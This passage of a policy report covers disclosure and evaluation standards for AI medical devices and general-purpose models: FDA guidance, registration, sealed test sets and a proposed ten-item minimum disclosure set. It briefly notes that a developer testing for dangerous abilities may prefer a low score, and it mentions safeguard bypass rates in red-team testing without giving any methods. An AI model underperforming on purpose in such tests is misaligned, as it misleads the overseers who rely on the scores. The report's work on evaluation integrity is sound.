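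A vague registration isn't much use. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (2024) reports that researchers had registered 195 of 209 trials (93%) in advance. They had adequately registered 79% of the primary outcomes but only 5% of the analysis plans. Without a fixed analysis plan, a researcher can still try several calculations and publish the most favourable. Readers also have to compare the published results with the registered plan, which is often worthwhile. The COMPare project did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that the researchers had added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying so.

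Registration is weaker protection for the retrospective tests that most AI devices undergo. The data already exist, so a company could run its program on them first and register the plan afterwards. Even an accurate registry date would prove little unless someone else controlled the data.

### Leaked data and sealed test sets

An outsider usually can't rule out, from a public summary, that the company trained its program on test data. In the Disease X example, the training data come from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the test sites are labelled A to E. If the letters refer to the same hospitals in both datasets, about 41% of the test patients came from hospitals that had supplied training data. If the letters were assigned separately for each dataset, there may be no overlap. The summary describes the two datasets as independent, but that doesn't settle whether they share hospitals.

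The FDA asks companies to keep test data away from the people developing the model, and to describe in the submission how they do so. An outsider could be more confident of this separation if a third party, such as a university or a public agency, held the test data. The company would send in its finished program, and the third party would run it and publish the score. The London comparison worked in much the same way.

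A sealed set becomes less reliable each time a company uses it. A company that submits 20 slightly different versions and keeps the best will benefit from luck, so the holder should limit attempts and publish how many there were. Sealing is also harder for a general-purpose model that runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there and the developer could store them. Fresh questions for each major release would reduce this risk but make scores harder to compare.

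### Faulty reference standards and audits

In the Disease X example, an ultrasound scan of the heart determines who is counted as ill. If 500 of the 16,600 patients who tested negative on both the scan and the program actually had the disease, the sensitivity would be 76% instead of 84%, but the published table would be the same.

A company can make the problem worse by rechecking only the cases where the program and the reference standard disagreed. Suppose experts review the 3,400 false alarms and the 800 missed cases, and decide that 400 of the false alarms were real disease and 100 of the missed cases were healthy. Sensitivity rises from 84% to 87%, and the positive predictive value from 55% to 61%. The experts' decisions may all be correct, but every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the review can only raise the program's scores. Nobody has looked for errors among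 the 20,800 patients on whom the program and the reference standard agreed. The FDA considers results revised in this way invalid.

An auditor can do better by drawing a random sample that includes the agreements. If 500 of the 16,600 cleared patients had the disease, a sample of 300 would contain about nine of them, and the chance of drawing none would be about one in 10,000. The auditor would still need a good way to recognise the disease. A second reading of the same scans would catch careless mistakes, but if the scans don't show the disease, the auditor would need another test or later medical records.

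## The least that should be published, and the objections

An outsider can't begin most of these checks unless the company has published the necessary facts, such as the number of ill patients or the date of the test plan. Several groups have listed what companies and researchers should disclose, but few of these lists are binding.

### Six disclosure standards

The most important list of what to publish about AI devices is in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. The FDA recommends that companies use the public summary to explain how the device uses AI, what type of model it contains and what the model's limitations are. It also recommends that they describe the size, source and demographics of the training and test data, and how they kept the two independent. Companies can present this in a model card, but the FDA doesn't require one.

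STARD-AI is a checklist for researchers writing up studies of diagnostic accuracy. It extends an older checklist, STARD, which already includes counts of right and wrong results, the reference standard, the registration number and the source of funding. The new items cover datasets, the AI itself and algorithmic bias.

HTI-1, a rule that the US health department finalised in December 2023, covers the software in which hospitals keep patient records. It requires developers with federal certification to show users a set of "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, training data and validation. In December 2025 the department proposed to drop this requirement, so a hospital should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

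The other three standards were written for general-purpose AI. STREAM is for reports on chemical and biological tests. *Audit Cards* focuses on the testers, including their access and conflicts of interest. Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, are for AI tests of any kind.

| Standard | What it asks for | Of whom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | How the device uses AI; model type and limits; training and test data; statistical uncertainty; plans for updates | Companies seeking authorisation for an AI device | No, and it would not be when final |
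| STARD-AI | Full account of one accuracy study | Researchers publishing the study | Only if a journal insists |
| HTI-1 | Purpose, training data and validation of predictive tools, shown to users | Developers of certified health-record software | Yes when adopted; repeal proposed in December 2025 |
| STREAM | 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological test | AI developers | No |
| *Audit Cards* | Who tested, with what access and what conflicts of interest | Evaluators of AI systems | No |
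| Evaluation Cards | Design, preparation, running and reporting of a test | Anyone who publishes AI test results | No |

For devices, STARD-AI comes closest to what a checker needs. But it covers one study at a time, so a report that fully followed it wouldn't reveal a second study with worse results. Companies also don't have to publish a journal article at all.

Oddly, the FDA's list doesn't mention the reference standard, pass marks or results by subgroup, and it doesn't expressly include the device's accuracy. The agency leaves performance to the optional model card and a sample summary.

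Reuel's team based Evaluation Cards on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run or use AI tests. Evaluators can leave fields blank, because earlier forms demanded a lot of work and few developers adopted them. Software fills in most of each card from public sources, which saves work but can't supply facts that nobody has published. For the median benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation was available. The team leaves pilot runs and plans made before a test to other systems, such as registries, so a card wouldn't normally reveal an unreported test.

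### The FDA guidance is still a draft

The FDA had not finished its guidance by the end of its fiscal year in September 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version on that year's B-list. A companion page, FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, defines the B-list as documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". In fiscal 2025, the agency published only one document from its B-list, compared with ten from its A-list.

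In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said staff were still looking at comments on the draft, MedTech Dive reported. AI guidance is again among the priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor.

The FDA aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period, which for this draft means by about April 2028. It did so for 106 of the 118 drafts it issued in fiscal years 2016 to 2022 (90%). But withdrawing a draft or reopening it for comments also counts as acting, so the chance of a final version by then is probably lower than 90%.

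Even final guidance would only be advice. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required". But an existing rule requires a 510(k) summary to be detailed enough for a reader to understand the basis for finding the device substantially equivalent. If the FDA cleared a program because of its accuracy, a summary that omits the accuracy, or the number of patients used to measure it, hardly meets this standard. The rule also lets the FDA ask for anything else it reasonably thinks necessary, so the agency could probably require much of the following minimum set for 510(k) devices without a new law.

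### Ten items and the checks they allow

A minimum set should include only facts that allow a reader to check something. Ten items pass that test:

| Item | What a device company would publish | What a reader could check | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The version tested, the version on sale and the changes between them | Whether the results belong to the product on offer | Add safeguards, tools and reasoning effort |
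| Intended use | Patients, users, setting and task | Whether the test resembles the use | The use or danger that each claim covers |
| Test data | Sites, years and equipment; any overlap with the sites that supplied training data | Whether the validation was external | Source of the prompts; any use of that source in training |
| Counts | Right and wrong results for cases and non-cases, overall and by subgroup | Accuracy, confidence intervals, impossible percentages | Failures and attempts, by language and user group |
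| Reference standard | Who or what decided the right answer, and any later revisions | How far the score depends on the judge | The grader and its measured error rate |
| Timing and registration | Dates of data collection and testing; link to a dated plan | Whether the plan came first | Same |
| Criteria | The pass mark for each claim, and when the company set it | Whether the company moved the mark | Same, including what result would have stopped the release |
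| Every test | All tests of the claim on versions meant for release | Whether the company chose the best result | Same |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid and who could block publication | Independence | Same, plus the tester's level of access |
| Known failures | Patients, equipment and conditions with poor results | Whether the buyer has any of them | Types of failure, without instructions for causing them |

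Percentages are not a good substitute for the counts. In principle, a reader can work out how many patients were ill from the three usual percentages:

prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = [positive predictive value ÷ (1 − positive predictive value)] × [(1 − specificity) ÷ sensitivity]

But suppose a company tested 10,000 patients and reports a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 60%. The formula gives about 164 ill patients. If the company rounded its specificity from 98.5%, there were 244, and if it rounded from 99.5%, there were 83. Rounding the specificity makes the number of ill patients uncertain by a factor of about three, and the confidence interval for the sensitivity depends on that number.

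The counts take up little space. Two sexes, three age bands, six racial groups and four scanner brands make 15 subgroups. Four counts for each subgroup and four for the overall result make 64 numbers, or 128 for a product with two approved thresholds. Software that measures organ volume has no cases or non-cases to count, so its maker would give the number of patients and the size of the errors in each group.

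The requirement to list every test needs a limit, because developers score unfinished versions of a program thousands of times. The list should cover any test that relates to a public claim and was run on a version the company considered releasing. A company could evade this by calling each failed version an experiment, so it should also state how many times it scored any version on the final test set.

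### An answer for every item

For each of the ten items, the company should have to give the information, say that it did not do the work, or say that it is withholding the information and why. A fourth answer, "not applicable", would also need a reason and would suit a scanner that makes no diagnosis.

Under this rule, a gap in a summary would no longer be ambiguous. In the audit by Wu's team, the share of devices tested at more than one site could have been anywhere from 28% to 97%. Answers from every company would have narrowed that range to a single figure, unless some companies withheld theirs. Companies can evidently give negative answers, since many of the documents that Windecker's team read state that there was no clinical study.

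An explicit answer also carries more legal risk than silence. A company that omits a multi-hospital test from its summary may have broken no rule, but one that tells the FDA it ran such a test when it didn't has made a false statement to a federal agency.

The minimum set of disclosures does not require new tests. A small company could answer "not done" to several items and still comply, and buyers would decide whether the missing tests matter. The set also leaves out patient records, source code and the model itself, so readers can't use it to detect convincingly fabricated data.

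### What changes for general-purpose models

Registration, pass marks, the list of tests and the tester's identity apply almost unchanged to a general-purpose model. Intended use is the hardest item to adapt, because people use these models for nearly everything. A developer can't describe a test population for every use, but it can describe one for each safety claim it makes.

Developers would also have to publish the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools used in testing, all of which STREAM already covers. Device makers don't need to report these details because they have every reason to get the best possible score from their products, whereas a developer testing for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score.

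### The FDA's paper on generative AI devices

The two kinds of product may soon overlap. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, although MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that it is seeking views, not proposing policy. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

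The FDA's main idea is to assess these devices somewhat as society assesses doctors, with exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results by other means, such as real patient inputs, actors playing patients, or a trial run alongside normal care.

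Lenz points out that the FDA doesn't discuss how a company should set acceptance criteria for a product whose answers vary. One option is to limit the rate of dangerous answers. If none occur in *n* independent tests, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). A company that wanted to claim fewer than one dangerous answer in 1,000 would need about 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers. It would have to publish the number of tests, because finding no dangerous answers in 50 tests is compatible with a rate of nearly 6%.

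The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. If it did, a summary written only at clearance would leave out the best evidence. Suppose a device detects 90 of 100 cases before clearance, a sensitivity of 90% with an interval from about 82% to 95%. Monitoring then finds that it detected 860 of the next 1,000 cases, or 86%, with an interval from 84% to 88%. The summary would still show buyers the 90% figure unless the company had to update it.

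Another suggestion is that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily give the FDA a "master file" about a model, which might include a model card. Companies that build devices on the model could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Such files are normally confidential, so the FDA might learn things about a model that its public system card leaves out. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to show its own product is safe and effective. The device's public summary should at least name the model and its version, because a developer's update could change how the device behaves even if the device company changes nothing.

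RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want the makers to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, wants oversight in proportion to risk.

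The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, objects to broad claims of "competency". It wants tests of specific clinical tasks that identify where a system performs reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. These tests would give a company most of what it needs for the item on known failures. The Chamber also wants industry to help develop the evaluation standards, which is sensible for technical details but gives companies a say in how demanding the tests will be.

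### Trade secrets

Companies have good reason to keep their source code and training methods secret, and the FDA's draft guidance excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information from the public summary. But the FDA asks for the size and source of the datasets in the same passage, so it evidently doesn't regard these as secret in general. A competitor couldn't copy a program from its error counts. ScreenPoint has published the number of exams with and without cancer for Transpara, even though other companies sell rival products.

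Hospital names are more sensitive, because a contract for data can be commercially valuable. A company could instead describe a site as "a teaching hospital in Ohio that supplied no training data", which would be enough for most readers. A list of failed tests might also help competitors avoid the same mistakes. This disadvantage is real but modest if the list covers only versions that the company considered releasing, and without the list readers can't detect selective reporting.

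### Patient privacy

Very small counts can reveal private information about a patient, even though they contain no names. Suppose a summary states that a named rural hospital supplied one patient over 80 from a particular racial group, and that this patient had the disease. A neighbour who knew the patient took part would learn her diagnosis.

Companies can avoid most of this risk by publishing separate tables for age, race and hospital instead of one table that combines all three. They can also merge very small groups. Hiding a single group isn't enough, because a reader can subtract the others from the total. If 60 patients were ill and the published groups account for 58, the hidden group had two.

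Merging groups hides results for the patients researchers know least about. The company should give the full table to the regulator and state publicly which groups it merged. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold separate results for men and women in a test of several hundred patients, because both groups are large.

### Cost, and one rule for every product

RAPS reported that AdvaMed, the main American trade association for device makers, complained that the FDA's draft guidance did not fully acknowledge existing rules on risk management and quality systems. AdvaMed also warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring after sale, according to Healthcare Dive. These comments predate the generative AI paper and don't specifically concern publication, but a small company could make the same complaint about the minimum set.

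The duplication argument is reasonable when two regulators ask for the same file, but it is less convincing here because hospitals can't read confidential quality-system records. Most of the ten items should already be in a good submission, and a company needs the 64 counts to calculate the subgroup results that the FDA asks for. Writing up the items should cost far less than the test did. Registration and outside testing would cost more, but a company could answer that it had done neither.

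A small company might still lose sales to a larger one that can afford more tests. California exempts smaller AI developers from its strictest duties, which makes some sense for a law about catastrophic risk. Exempting small device makers would be harder to justify, because a missed tumour does the same harm whoever made the software. Asking for less detail about low-risk products would be fairer, and consistent with the risk-based rules that AdvaMed and the AMA have called for.

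RAPS reported that AdvaMed has also argued against one-size-fits-all labels for generative AI products, because some need more explanation than others. But companies could answer a fixed list of questions and still explain their results at any length, and buyers could still compare the number of patients or the pass mark.

### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Publishing a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model could help someone who wants to use it. A developer can instead publish the type of failure, how often it occurred, how serious it was and whether the developer has fixed it. A statement such as "Testers got past the biology safeguards in four of 200 attempts, and two of the four methods still work" informs readers without giving an attacker much help. In the rare cases where even this is dangerous, the developer could report the details to an independent body,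 as Reed's team suggests, and publish that body's conclusion. For most medical devices, withholding the details is the greater danger. A warning that a program does badly on one brand of scanner can prevent harm and seems hard to misuse.

The minimum set doesn't require developers to publish their test questions, which could leak into a later model's training data. A developer can instead describe where the questions came from and publish one or two examples that it then stops using in its tests.

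A developer can also prove later that it didn't swap the questions. Before the test, it runs the file of questions through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code with the date. An auditor who later receives the file can repeat the calculation, and if even one word has changed, the code will almost certainly be different. Nobody can feasibly recover a long, unpredictable file from its code, so the method also works for a confidential test plan. It doesn't prove that the developer kept the questions out of training, so the auditor would still have to check that.

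### Box-ticking

A company could fill in every field and still tell the reader very little. For example, it could fill in the item on criteria with "The device met the predetermined acceptance criteria" without stating what those criteria were.

A form could do harm by making a weak product look respectable. The FDA recommends model cards partly because research has found that they can increase users' trust and understanding, and it adds that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. That is welcome if the device is good, but people may trust any device with a tidy card, whatever the card says. The FDA's draft doesn't address that possibility.

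The best protection is to ask for facts that someone can check. Vague wording can't satisfy a request for four counts, and a reader can use the counts to recalculate the results and find errors like those in the FDA's fictitious example. The answers should also be tied to a particular claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence for it, the limits of its use, and what will happen if the evidence falls short, such as a narrower use or withdrawal of the claim. In the paper's example, a program's accuracy on photographs supports the claim that it detects diabetic eye disease, but further tests are needed before a clinic relies on it to guide referrals.

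A score that counts completed fields would bring back box-ticking. Auditors should check a random sample of the answers against the confidential file, because a company that expects a check has more reason to answer carefully.

### Whether confidential review is enough

FDA reviewers can read the full submission and question the company, and they know more about testing than most buyers. One objection to publishing more is therefore that it would mainly give laypeople figures to misread. AdvaMed has made a related argument against independent assurance laboratories, saying they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product properly.

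Confidential review is the better safeguard against products that should not be sold at all, and the minimum set does not replace it. But reviewers on the 510(k) route judge substantial equivalence, not whether a device will work on a particular hospital's patients and machines. The Swiss screening programme needed to compare its own mammography machines with those in iCAD's tests. Regulators can't do that for every buyer, but it would take a buyer only a few minutes with a table of the machines tested.

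The providers' position on the generative AI paper leads to the same conclusion. If makers are best placed to evaluate their products, hospitals will depend on the makers' tests and need to know what those tests covered.

The argument from confidential review is much weaker for general-purpose models, which need no regulator's approval in the United States or the European Union.

The FDA warns in its draft guidance that telling users about a significant risk, such as poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it. If a program misses half the cancers in women with dense breasts, clear disclosure helps, but the company should also fix the program or stop selling it for those women.
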